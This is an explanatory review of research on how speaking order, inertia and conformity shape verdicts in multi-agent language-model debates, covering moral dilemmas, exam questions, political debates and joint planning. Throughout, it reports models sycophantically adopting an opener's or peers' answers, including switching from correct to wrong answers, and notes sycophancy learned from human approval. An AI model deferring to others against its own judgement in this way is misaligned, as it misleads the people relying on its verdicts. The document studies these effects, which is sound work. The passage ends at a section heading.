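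The stopping rule strengthens the opener's position, because the debate ends if the second speaker endorses the opener's opinion. In nine out of ten debates that Claude opened against GPT-4.1, Claude gave an opinion, GPT-4.1 endorsed it, and the debate ended without Claude having to answer an objection.

With three agents, nearly every debate ended in agreement. When Claude opened, almost 90% ended in the first round, whichever of the other two spoke next. When GPT-4.1 opened, the outcome depended on whether Claude spoke second or third. In the order GPT-4.1, Gemini, Claude, the group blamed only the other party in over 70% of dilemmas, close to GPT-4.1's own tendency. In the order GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini, the shift towards GPT-4.1's preferred verdict disappeared. This is probably because Gemini follows whatever verdict it reads, so Claude faces two matching verdicts when it speaks last but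 can disagree before Gemini joins GPT-4.1 when it speaks second. GPT-4.1 also changed its verdict significantly more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

The first speaker doesn't always determine the group's verdict. A group of two followers and one independent model tends to adopt the verdict of whoever the followers heard before committing themselves. Changing the independent model's place in the speaking order can therefore affect the outcome as much as changing who speaks first.

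In one published transcript, a man in Britain doesn't want to spend his savings on a trip to Disney's park in Florida, which his girlfriend has made a condition of staying together. Gemini spoke first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude found neither at fault, since two people may simply want different things. GPT-4.1, speaking third, wrote that it agreed with Claude. All three repeated their verdicts in the second round. In the third, Gemini switched to blaming both, which neither of the others had proposed, arguing that the man could have looked harder for a compromise. In the fourth, it joined the others and wrote that it was "reverting" to the view that neither was at fault, although it had never held that view. No new facts about the couple had come up. Gemini may have changed its verdict because of Claude's case against blaming the girlfriend, or because the other two had repeated the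 same verdict for three rounds, and its explanation is consistent with both.

### The statistical model

To separate a model's habits from the effects of the discussion, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one equation to all the debates. It gives every possible verdict v a score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · (1 if v was the model's own last verdict, otherwise 0) + γ_prev · n_prev + γ_within · n_within

The probability that the model gives a verdict is the exponential of that verdict's score, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all five verdicts. In the score, θ is the model's general tendency to give the verdict, which corresponds to its default. φ is how strongly the facts of the dilemma favour the verdict, and it is the same for every model. α is inertia, the bonus a verdict gets because the model gave it in the previous round. The last two terms measure conformity. One is based on how often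 the model has seen the verdict in earlier rounds, and the other on how often agents have already given it in the current round. In a synchronous debate, the second count is always zero.

The odds of a verdict are the probability that it is given divided by the probability that it isn't. Scores are added together, so their effects on the odds multiply. The table gives each estimate and, in brackets, the factor by which it multiplies the odds. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, took part in a separate set of debates.

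| Model | Inertia (α) | Each match in earlier rounds (γ_prev) | Each match in the current round (γ_within) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.11 (8.3) | 0.26 (1.3) | 2.16 (8.7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.50 (4.5) | 0.38 (1.5) | 0.05 (1.05) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.04 (2.8) | 0.01 (1.0) | 1.65 (5.2) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.29 (9.9) | 0.88 (2.4) | 0.50 (1.6) |

Suppose GPT-4.1 would choose "the poster is at fault" with a probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. If one earlier speaker in the same round gives that verdict, the odds rise to 0.25 × 8.7, or about 2.2, and the probability rises to 68%. (A refit of the equation in an appendix gives a coefficient of 2.21, which means a factor of 9.1 and a probability of 70%.) After two such speakers, the probability would be 95%. After one, Gemini would go from 20% to 57%, and Claude from 20% to 21%.

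The same coefficient has a much smaller effect on a clear case. If GPT-4.1 would give a verdict only 1% of the time, one earlier speaker who gives that verdict raises the figure to about 8%. Order effects are therefore largest on contested dilemmas, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the most contested ones they had.

### Stubborn in one protocol, compliant in the other

GPT-4.1 has the highest inertia of the three main models and also the highest conformity within a round. These results are compatible because inertia can only affect a model that has already given a verdict. In a synchronous debate, GPT-4.1 gives its first verdict before it sees the other agent's. The other agent's verdict then counts as one from an earlier round and multiplies the odds by only 1.3, compared with 8.3 for GPT-4.1's own. In a round-robin debate, GPT-4.1 has not yet given a verdict when it first speaks in second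 place, and the opener's verdict multiplies the odds by 8.7.

The estimates allow a rough comparison. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two verdicts on a case and would not give any of the other three. In the synchronous debate, the model happens to give one of the two verdicts and its partner gives the other. In the round-robin debate, the partner has already spoken when the model's first turn comes.

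| Model | Chance of keeping its own verdict in round two, answering together | Chance of adopting the opener's verdict, speaking second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 62% |

In real debates GPT-4.1 kept its verdict even more often than 86% of the time, presumably because it was seldom evenly torn and had opened with the verdict it preferred. But the comparison shows that when GPT-4.1 has no view on a case, it can still resist firmly under one protocol and agree almost automatically under the other. It would therefore be a mistake to call the model "stubborn" or "sycophantic" based on one protocol.

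*Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) offers evidence that models are swayed more by a moral rating when it is labelled as their own. Models rated 78 moral dilemmas from 1 to 7, then saw the same dilemmas again with a planted rating that they had not favoured. Only the stated source of that rating varied. When the prompt falsely presented it as the model's own previous answer, GPT-4o came to prefer it to its original favourite in 91% of trials. The figure was 44% when the prompt attributed the rating to the user and 17% when it attributed it to another AI.

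The effect was much weaker in newer models. In a companion test that described the planted rating as a previous answer, GPT-4o switched in 90% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 19% and GPT-5.4 in 12%. A model that resists a planted answer may still be reluctant to change one it actually gave. Still, much of GPT-4.1's inertia may come from a tendency to defer to earlier answers, which its successors have partly lost.

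The within-round coefficient is harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from social psychology between informational conformity, where a speaker treats others' answers as evidence, and normative conformity, where a speaker wants to avoid conflict or gain acceptance. They note that researchers have mostly tested language models on questions with correct answers, where following a peer can be a sensible way to find out what is true. GPT-4.1's factor of 8.7 could reflect either kind of conformity. It could also reflect persuasion by good arguments, because the second speaker reads the opener's reasons as well as its verdict, and the equation includes only verdicts. The synchronous result is evidence against persuasion as the main explanation, because GPT-4.1 read the same sort of arguments from the same models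 there, one round later, and barely changed its verdicts.

### How far to trust the estimates

Sachdeva and van Nuenen compared their equation with simpler and richer versions using the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better. The score was 92,233 with only the model's defaults and the dilemma's effects, 85,263 once inertia was added, and 77,734 once each model also had its own conformity terms. Much of that last improvement depends on letting the models differ, because a version in which all three shared the same two conformity coefficients scored 81,363. An average "conformity of language models" would therefore describe none of them well.

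A richer version, which lets inertia and conformity interact, fits better still, at 75,640. In this version, another agent's verdict can have a different effect when it matches the model's own last verdict. All the interactions are positive. An earlier speaker who repeats Claude's last verdict multiplies the odds that Claude gives it again by about 12, on top of inertia. An earlier speaker with any other verdict multiplies the odds that Claude adopts that verdict by 0.8. Claude's coefficient of 0.05 in the simpler equation is therefore an average over two different reactions. The published description of Claude as unaffected by speaking order is right about opposing verdicts, but Claude does respond to earlier speakers who agree with it.

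Another version of the equation adds a term for whatever the answers within one debate have in common that the other terms don't capture. This lowers the within-round factor from 8.7 to about 6.2 for GPT-4.1 and from 5.2 to 3.7 for Gemini. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the exact factors are less certain than their narrow published margins of error suggest.

None of these versions rules out the possibility that a model would have changed its verdict on a second reading with no other agent present. Testing that requires a separate control.

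### Different instructions

Sachdeva and van Nuenen deleted the passage that warned models against switching verdicts for the sake of agreement and put the correct verdict above consensus. Models in synchronous debate changed their verdicts about as often as before, so the passage had not been reducing those changes.

A version that gave consensus and correctness equal importance made GPT-4.1 change its verdict five times as often against Claude and eighteen times as often against Gemini. Its original rate was so low that it still revised 40% less often than Claude and 76% less often than Gemini. Surprisingly, the extra revisions barely raised the share of debates that ended in agreement. Agents often moved to different verdicts, and sometimes they swapped positions.

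When each agent had instructions to win, GPT-4.1 never changed its verdict in either pairing, and significantly fewer debates reached agreement. The other models changed their verdicts slightly less often than before, though the drop for Claude against GPT-4.1 was too small to rule out chance.

All these variations used synchronous debate. Instructions can raise or lower the models' inertia, but their ranking by inertia stays roughly the same. It is still unknown whether a sentence in the prompt could stop GPT-4.1 from following Claude when GPT-4.1 speaks second.

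### Other models

DeepSeek-V3.2 resembled GPT-4.1 in the synchronous debates, where it rarely changed its verdict and mostly blamed only the other party. Unlike GPT-4.1, it did not start following the other model when it spoke second, and one earlier verdict in the same round multiplied its odds of giving that verdict by only 1.6. Sachdeva and van Nuenen conclude that DeepSeek lacks conformity. That fits its behaviour within a round, but its coefficient for verdicts in earlier rounds, 0.88, is the highest of the four models. DeepSeek seems to yield slowly, if at all, to a verdict repeated across rounds.

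The study compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The small version, with 8 billion parameters, failed to reach agreement in 28% to 31% of its debates with the three main models, about twice as often as the version with 70 billion. Yet it also had the highest change-of-verdict rate in the study, 45%. It changed its verdict in 21% of the debates that never reached agreement, compared with 5% to 8% for other models. A high revision rate can mean that a model is responding to what the others write, or that its verdict is unstable whatever they write. Instability seems the better explanation for the small Llama.

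Claude resists the first speaker's influence but revises its verdict after an objection to it, while Gemini yields in both settings and DeepSeek in neither. The first-speaker effect therefore depends on the model and the protocol, so researchers who change the models need to measure it again.

### Do the agents come to share reasons?

Agreement on a verdict would be more reassuring if the agents also came to agree on the reasons for it. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy, honest communication or child welfare. They measured the overlap between two explanations as the number of values they shared divided by the number of distinct values across both. For two explanations with five values each, two shared values give an overlap of 0.25 and three give 0.43.

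The overlap averaged between 0.40 and 0.48 when agents agreed on the verdict and between 0.25 and 0.30 when they disagreed. The next table covers only debates that began in disagreement.

| Pair | Debates that reached agreement: first round → last | Debates that never did: first round → last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.30 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.43 | 0.27 → 0.31 |
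| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 0.27 → 0.42 | 0.23 → 0.27 |

The models' stated values converge when their verdicts do, and hardly at all otherwise. The direction of influence also matches the revision rates. After changing their verdicts, Claude and Gemini often cited values of personal liberty that GPT-4.1 had raised and they had not. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted the values of empathy and understanding.

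The values that the agents cite may converge because the agents change their verdicts, rather than cause those changes. An agent that switches for any reason has to write a paragraph defending its new verdict, and the obvious material is the paragraph its partner has just written. Persuasion through values would produce the same convergence, but another of the experiments favours the first explanation. When the instructions told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding, they cited that value 20% to 40% more often, while the number of rounds and the change-of-verdict rates hardly changed. Models can therefore cite at least this value much more often without becoming noticeably more or less likely to change their verdicts.

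The labels are rough. When Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the same explanations twice, the two sets overlapped by about 0.64. One of the researchers labelled 100 explanations by hand and matched the model at about 0.53, only a little above the overlap between two different agents who agree. The gap in overlap between agents who agree and agents who disagree is large enough to hold despite this noise, but claims about which value persuaded which model are less well supported.

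### What one run of each debate can establish

Each debate ran only once, but speaking order clearly affected these models. First-round agreement was near 90% in one order and 40% in the other. Chance cannot explain that gap, because across 1,000 dilemmas a percentage near one half has a sampling margin of about three points either way.

A single run in each order cannot show whether order or chance changed the verdict on a given dilemma, so nobody knows how many verdicts depend on the order. Totals give only a lower limit on how many verdicts differed between orders. If one order produces ten percentage points more "other party at fault" verdicts than another, at least a tenth of the dilemmas ended differently. The true share could be several times larger, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Some of those verdicts would also have changed if the debate had been rerun in the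 same order.

The models are also out of date. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the most advanced ones that answered without a separate reasoning stage and whose training data ended before the posts appeared. Current models usually reason at length before they answer. That might let a second speaker form its own view before weighing the first speaker's, and so reduce the first-speaker effect. The model might equally use the extra reasoning to rationalise what it has just read.

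### Later evidence on moral questions

No one appears to have published a replication with reasoning models or with another set of moral cases by December 2026. *When Order Matters*, a September 2026 paper on debates in which agents speak in turn, still states that researchers had not systematically isolated the effect of speaking order. Other work on moral debate has tested different variables, such as persona, rather than speaking order. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) assigned agents ages, genders, countries, social classes, ideologies and personalities, then had them argue over 131 dilemmas about relationships. These personas affected both the agents' opening positions and the outcomes of the debates.

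In the closest later test, Wang and Koch varied how many agents stood on each side. An agent first rated a dilemma. Three copies of the same model then argued for ratings the experimenters had assigned them, and the first agent rated the dilemma again. The number of copies supporting the first agent's original view ranged from zero to three. The seven models tested included GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, both from 2026.

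Two smaller models, Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5, lost confidence more or less steadily as the number of opponents grew. The probability Phi-4 gave its original rating rose by 25 percentage points when all three copies supported it, rose by 18 with two supporters, fell by 9 with one and fell by 36 with none. This roughly fits Sachdeva and van Nuenen's equation, in which each additional verdict adds the same amount to the score.

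By contrast, each of the five more capable models became more confident in its original rating, on average, even when two of the three copies opposed it. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max gained more confidence with one ally and two opponents than with three allies. When all three copies opposed them, GPT-5.4 lost 38 points of confidence, GPT-4o lost 15 and Qwen-3.7-Max lost 13, while DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini still gained more than 20. In that condition, the capable models ended with less than 50% confidence in their original rating in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for the two small models.

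If the same holds in round-robin debate, simply counting earlier verdicts will not reliably predict what happens in larger groups. One dissenter among the early speakers could almost completely prevent a later agent from being swayed, and a unanimous opening could have far more effect than the sum of its individual verdicts. The three-way debates also suggest this, since the group adopted GPT-4.1's opening verdict when Gemini spoke next but not when Claude spoke between them.

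But in Wang and Koch's design, the agent always gives its verdict before it hears from the others, as in a synchronous debate. GPT-4.1 also looked independent under that condition. The part of the original experiment that most needs repeating is the one in which a model speaks last, to test whether GPT-5.4 or its successors would stay as independent without having already given a verdict.

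## Speaking order in political, factual and planning tasks

Outside ethics, researchers have varied the speaking order in exam questions, political arguments and joint planning, often with newer models or longer discussions than in the Reddit dilemma debates. Early speakers usually have more influence on the outcome, but later speakers do better in some tasks, and these exceptions help explain the early advantage.

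### Exam questions

In *When Order Matters*, two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model debated multiple-choice questions. The paper tested ten weak–strong pairings drawn from seven models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout, and each pairing debated about 800 questions from four benchmarks. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and the majority of their final answers decided the result. The stronger model spoke first in every round in one condition and last in the other.

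To measure influence, the experimenters first had each model answer alone. They then took the questions on which the two models had disagreed and the group had ended on one of their two answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Across all questions, the group was right 68.8% of the time with the stronger model first and 66.4% with it last. The stronger models averaged 62.3% correct alone, so discussion helped in either order.

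| Benchmark | Strong agent's influence, speaking first | Speaking last | Group accuracy, strong agent first | Strong agent last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (reasoning in many subjects) | 82% | 63% | 75% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75% | 54% | 61% | 59% |
| SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) | 81% | 45% | 54% | 49% |
| AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) | 81% | 73% | 85% | 84% |

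Speaking order mattered least on algebra and most on SuperGPQA, where the weaker pair won most of the disagreements if it spoke first. An agent can check an algebra answer by redoing the calculation. Many SuperGPQA questions depend on specialised knowledge, so an agent that is unsure has little basis for rejecting two matching answers. This explanation fits the pattern, but four benchmarks are too few to confirm it.

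Accuracy reflects only a small part of the order effect. About 45% of questions counted towards the influence measure, so a 21-point difference in that measure means that order changed the winning side on at least 9% of all questions. Accuracy changed by only 2.3 points because many of these changes replaced one wrong answer with another, and some replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Better models lost less influence by speaking last. Gemini 3 Flash won 87% of disagreements when it spoke first and 69% when it spoke last, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 73% to 48%. More generally, the advantage of speaking first shrank as the gap in ability widened. Extending the paper's fitted trend to models of equal ability suggests that a single agent facing two copies of another model would win about 69% of disagreements if it spoke first and 40% if it spoke last.

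The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of speaking first. A stronger agent that speaks last has already read two matching answers, so some of its lost influence may come from being outnumbered. The study did not test an order with the stronger agent in the middle.

In one published debate, language models were asked how engineers choose the dimensions of a key, the small metal part that locks a wheel to a shaft. Asked alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the choice depends on the diameter of the shaft. In the debate, two weaker agents first answered "the thickness of the key", and Gemini 2.5 Flash then gave the same answer without mentioning the shaft. No agent proposed the correct answer in any of the four rounds.

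### Instructions to resist or accommodate

The same study tried to restore the last speaker's influence by assigning personality traits to agents. Prompts told agents with "low agreeableness" to challenge flaws in others' reasoning and to keep their answers unless they met strong counter-evidence. Prompts told those with "high agreeableness" to accommodate others and favour compromise. Extraversion prompts changed how confidently agents presented their reasoning. The stronger agent always spoke last. The table shows changes in percentage points from the same debates without personality prompts.

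| Trait | Given to the strong agent: its influence | Group accuracy | Given to the weak agents: strong agent's influence | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low agreeableness | +9.6 | +1.6 | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| High agreeableness | −11.1 | −5.1 | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Low extraversion | −4.1 | −2.5 | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| High extraversion | −3.0 | −2.2 | +3.9 | +0.1 |

When told to resist, the strong agent regained nearly half of the influence it had lost by speaking last. This is evidence that a few sentences in the prompt can make a late speaker more independent. Sachdeva and van Nuenen did not test this, since they varied their instructions only in synchronous debate.

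Whichever side received an extraversion prompt lost 3 to 4 points of influence, whether the prompt asked for more extraversion or less, so perhaps any personality prompt weakens an agent slightly. A condition with an entirely neutral personality would have tested this, but the study had none. Making the weak agents agreeable also shifted influence by 4 points, so agreeableness may not have caused that shift. The effects of prompting the strong agent to be more or less agreeable are too large to explain this way.

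Giving the stronger model more influence did not always improve accuracy. When the strong agent was resistant and the weak agents were accommodating, the strong agent won 71.4% of disagreements, compared with 68.4% when it alone had a personality prompt. But accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%, presumably because the weak agents gave up some correct answers.

### Political debates over ten rounds

A longer discussion might give late speakers time to recover. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) at University College London had three agents debate American politics. One agent played a Republican, one a Democrat and one an American with no stated party. They gave opening statements, argued in turn for ten rounds and then gave closing statements. The partisans tried to win over the neutral agent, which had instructions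 to listen to both sides. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated each statement's agreement with a political proposition on a scale from 1 to 7.

The researchers tried all six speaking orders and found that order had a significant effect on average attitudes towards abortion, climate change and gun violence, three of their four topics. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents tended to lean further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened, though a small difference may have remained.

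This suggests that the outcome of a debate that stops after a round or two depends largely on who opened it, and that ten rounds can remove most of the opener's influence. But the exam debates still had a 21-point order effect after four rounds. A few more rounds would probably not have reduced it, because accuracy and the share of unanimous groups had largely levelled off by the fourth round in a pilot test on 50 GPQA questions.

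The difference probably arose because the exam agents came to agree, after which none of them argued for the other answer. In the political debates, instructions tied each partisan to a party throughout, so the opposing arguments continued regardless of who opened. Those instructions work like the fixed anchors in Pokharel and Dantu's model, gradually reducing the effect of the opening. How long a debate must run therefore depends on whether the agents still disagree after the first round, since extra rounds only repeat the opener's verdict if they don't.

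Announcing the closing statement may also have reduced the differences between speaking orders. When the closing was announced, Republican agents moved sharply towards the Democrats' position on most topics, which Bandaru and colleagues attribute to the model's political lean. When they replaced the announced closing with an ordinary round, the Republicans' last statements stayed close to their average position in the middle rounds. Final attitudes may therefore have matched across speaking orders partly because the announcement drew agents back towards the model's default, and the ten rounds of argument may have contributed less than they seem to.

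### Debates that end when one side gives in

Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026), in *Beyond Inefficiency*, found that when two agents debated a motion, the one that spoke first won well over half the time, whichever side it argued. The advantage persisted even though the exchanges were fairly long. Each agent was instructed to convince the other, and they argued until they reached agreement. The motions included moral questions, such as whether to legalise assisted suicide and whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki was justified, as well as others, such as whether museums should be free.

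| Model | Opener's win rate when arguing for the motion | When arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 69% | 68% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66% | 66% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) | 58% | 62% |

In some debates one agent was deliberately toxic. Toxic agents won 60% to 61% of debates with Llama, 61% to 64% with gpt-oss and 74% to 75% with Mistral. For two of the three models, speaking first helped an agent win at least as much as being toxic did, though neither affects whether the motion is right.

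Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest anchoring and sycophancy as causes of the opener's advantage. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in human judgment in 1974. Sycophancy is a tendency to agree, which models may acquire when developers train them on human approval.

Turn-taking could produce some of the opener's advantage even if the two agents are equally stubborn and neither pays special attention to what came first. If both give in after hearing four opposing arguments, the second speaker hears its fourth on turn seven and gives in on turn eight, when the opener has heard only three. The opener therefore wins every such debate. Debates without toxicity lasted between 7.7 and 9.5 arguments on average, so this timing could matter. Letting both agents state their final positions simultaneously would remove the effect.

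People show a similar pattern. *When Order Matters* compares its result with human teams, citing a 1992 study by Suzanne Weisband of how the first person to advocate a position influenced groups that met face to face or through computers.

### Planning with private preferences

In joint planning, agents want different things, and what one agent reveals can help the next. *AI Tour Meeting* (Kikuta, 2026) had three agents, each with its own persona and preferences, plan a day trip. Agents took turns to discuss the trip or propose an itinerary, and the others voted on each proposal. Kikuta ran 50 meetings at each of three levels of conflict, and repeated every meeting three times so that each agent spoke once in each position.

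When preferences agreed, speaking position made no significant difference to how often the others accepted a proposal. When preferences were mixed or conflicting, the others accepted proposals from the second and third speakers significantly more often than those from the first. Kikuta suggests that later speakers had learned from earlier proposals and votes what the others would accept. Most of the first speaker's successful proposals came after it had asked the others for their views, while later speakers could often succeed without asking.

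Acceptance is a narrower measure than influence over the final plan. If the first speaker proposes a museum and a lake and the others reject the plan, a later speaker may keep the lake and replace the museum. If the group accepts this new plan, it counts as the later speaker's proposal, even though the lake was the first speaker's idea.

Calendar scheduling shows another disadvantage of speaking first. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had agents with private calendars arrange meetings while moving as few existing commitments as possible. First speakers revealed more about their calendars than later speakers did, the equivalent of 4.71 time slots compared with 3.78. They did not get significantly better schedules in return. The disruption from their rearrangements exceeded that of the best possible schedule by 1.84 on average, compared with 1.86 for later speakers.

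### The answer that comes last in the text

A late position can also help when agents judge a question with a right answer. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had ten agents debate synchronously, so no agent spoke first. The researchers changed only the order in which the other agents' answers appeared in each agent's prompt.

Placing the correct answers last improved accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.8% on logic puzzles and from 64.8% to 76.0% on geometry. GPT-4o mini gained about 3 or 4 points on the same tasks. The larger qwen-plus gained 4 points on geometry and nothing on logic, where it was already right 94% of the time.

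A more extreme test gave Qwen2.5-7B 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers to each of three logic puzzles. The model solved the puzzles in 0%, 4% and 2% of trials when it read the incorrect answers last, and in 94%, 100% and 78% when it read the correct ones last. Even 10 incorrect answers placed after 40 correct ones lowered accuracy to 50%, 52% and 20%.

Synchronous debate therefore removes speaking order but can still have a reading order. Most of the Reddit debates had no reading order because they involved only two agents, so each read a single other answer. Reading order also doesn't always matter. An experiment on GPQA questions found no effect from the order of peers' answers.

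### What may decide the direction

The first speaker can have an advantage even if models favor the last answer they read. Zhang and colleagues rearranged fixed answers, whereas in a round-robin debate the opening message changes what later agents write. Suppose A speaks first, B agrees, and C reads both. C reads B's answer last, but it repeats A's verdict, so a preference for the last answer helps A. If B disagrees with A, the same preference helps B. This could be why GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude, the model most likely to contradict an opener. The opener's advantage would then depend heavily on the second speaker.

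*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of debate systems, found that 39.1% of them leave the final decision to a designated agent that reviews the discussion. Unlike a debater, this judge reads a finished text, much as Zhang and colleagues' agents did, and may therefore favour whoever spoke last. The first speaker could still have influenced what the others wrote, so the two effects might partly cancel or reinforce each other. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary the speaking order independently of the order in which the judge reads the messages.

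The effect of speaking order also depends on the purpose of the discussion. Agents that judge a shared question can treat an early answer as evidence and adopt it. Agents that bargain have their own preferences, so they mainly learn from an early proposal what another agent wants. A later speaker can use that information without giving up its own aims. More rounds increase this advantage because each proposal and vote reveals more about what the other agents want. In a judging task, more rounds may add nothing once everyone agrees.

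### Applying these results to moral questions

Most moral deliberation among agents is set up as a judging task. The agents in Nora's case all answer the same question, so the exam debates are the closer comparison. If each agent instead represented a family member and they had to find an arrangement everyone could accept, the travel planners would be a better comparison, and speaking later might help. The designer's instructions may therefore determine which speaking position is favourable.

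The exam debates also suggest that order effects on moral questions could be large. In those debates, order mattered least when agents could check an answer by calculation and when one agent was much more capable than the others. Agents cannot check their answer to a contested dilemma this way, and copies of one model do not differ in ability. But models may have firmer defaults on familiar moral questions than on obscure technical ones, which would make them harder to sway.

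The remedies that raise accuracy don't carry over to moral questions, because nobody can place the most reliable moral judge first or the correct verdict last without already knowing which they are. Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem with ordinary questions and proposed placing the most widely shared answer last. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.6 points on logic and 3.6 on geometry, compared with more than 11 on each when the experimenters used the answer key to set the order. On a moral question, that rule would give extra weight to whichever verdict was already most common, even if it only reflected the model's default.

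The measure of influence does carry over to moral questions, because it compares the group's answer with what each agent answered alone and needs no answer key. Without those separate answers, a lost view can be missing from the record entirely. In the transcript of the debate about the shaft key, all three agents give the same answer from the start. The stronger model had answered differently when asked alone, and only that earlier answer shows the disagreement.

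## Experiments that separate peer influence from other causes of revision

An agent that changes its verdict after reading the others' answers might have changed it anyway. Language models often revise an answer when someone asks the question again, and every new round of a debate repeats the question. An experimenter who counts every change as conformity will therefore include some that the other agents didn't cause.

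Solitary revision can produce agreement. Suppose three copies of one model judge Nora's case, two answering "not wrong" and one "wrong". When a copy reconsiders alone, it drops "wrong" 60% of the time but "not wrong" only 10% of the time, because "not wrong" is the model's default answer. If all three reconsider once without seeing one another's answers, they will all answer "not wrong" in 49% of runs (0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9). In a record of verdicts, this would look like a minority giving way to a majority.

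BenchForm, an early benchmark of conformity, does not have the model answer a second time alone in any of its five conditions, so some of the errors it counts as conformity may be ordinary instability. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, put 3,299 multiple-choice questions to 11 models, first alone and then after six simulated agents had all given the same wrong answer. GPT-4o then missed 24% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, Llama 3.1 70B missed 9%, and the small Qwen2-7B missed 95%. In another condition, the simulated agents gave wrong answers in earlier rounds and then gave the right one. Llama 3.1 8B missed 91% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. BenchForm counts these errors as conformity too, although the model was rejecting what its peers had said.

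### Reconsidering alone

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) added the missing control. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro and disagreed on 1,048 of them, even though the temperature was zero. On 1,040 of the disputed questions, each copy then answered again in three separate branches, all starting from its first answer. It reconsidered alone in the control branch, saw the other copies' answers in the second, and saw their answers and reasons in the third. The table also gives the rates of change on disputed questions from GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark.

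| What the copy saw | Changed its answer, MMLU-Pro | Changed its answer, GPQA | Individual accuracy, disputed MMLU-Pro questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, nothing seen | – | – | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| Only its own answer | 37.0% | 39.2% | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| Peers' answers | 46.9% | 46.5% | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| Peers' answers and reasons | 50.6% | 51.1% | 45.9% | 77.35% |

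Half of the answers changed after debate, but 37% changed in the control, which had no debate. To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues excluded every case in which the copy had changed its answer alone. In the remaining 3,277 cases, after seeing its peers' answers, the copy adopted one of them 29.3% of the time.

In another 487 cases, the copy kept its answer when it saw only the others' answers but switched to one of them when it also saw their reasons. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 went from right to wrong, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. If the reasons were good, most of the switches should have corrected mistakes.

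Solitary reconsideration and an exchange of answers and reasons with peers both raised the majority vote's accuracy by a little over one percentage point from the initial vote, to 77.35%. Compared with solitary reconsideration, the exchange corrected the majority on 107 questions but made it wrong on 107 others, and it used 57% more tokens.

How often a model changes its answers without peers depends on the instruction and the model. On all 198 GPQA questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. Two fresh answers to the same question differed 22.4% of the time, so seeing its own earlier answer made the model more consistent. When working alone on disputed MMLU-Pro questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them reduced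 its revision.

Hao and colleagues also shuffled the order in which each copy read its peers' answers on GPQA, and the rate of conformity changed little, from 29.2% to 27.2%. This is weaker evidence against order effects than it seems, because a copy that favours the last answer it reads might switch just as often after a shuffle, but to different answers. Zhang and colleagues found their large effects by placing all the correct answers last, which a random shuffle does not do.

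The 29.3% figure rests on only one solitary answer per case. A copy that kept its answer once might have dropped it on a second solitary attempt, so some of the apparent conformity may still be chance. Conformity was most common among copies whose answer no peer shared, but chance could also explain this. When one of five identical copies gives a different answer from all the others, that answer is probably an unlikely draw, and a new draw would tend to match the others even without peer influence.

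A further experiment by Hao and colleagues gives clearer evidence of peer influence. They took 250 cases in which a copy was wrong and had kept that answer when working alone, and wrote the four peers' answers themselves. The copy switched to the right answer 5.6% of the time when no peer gave it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. The question and the copy's first answer stayed the same, so the peers' answers caused the difference. Peer influence can therefore be strong, but the share of revisions it causes in an ordinary debate is less certain.

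### The same answer without a speaker

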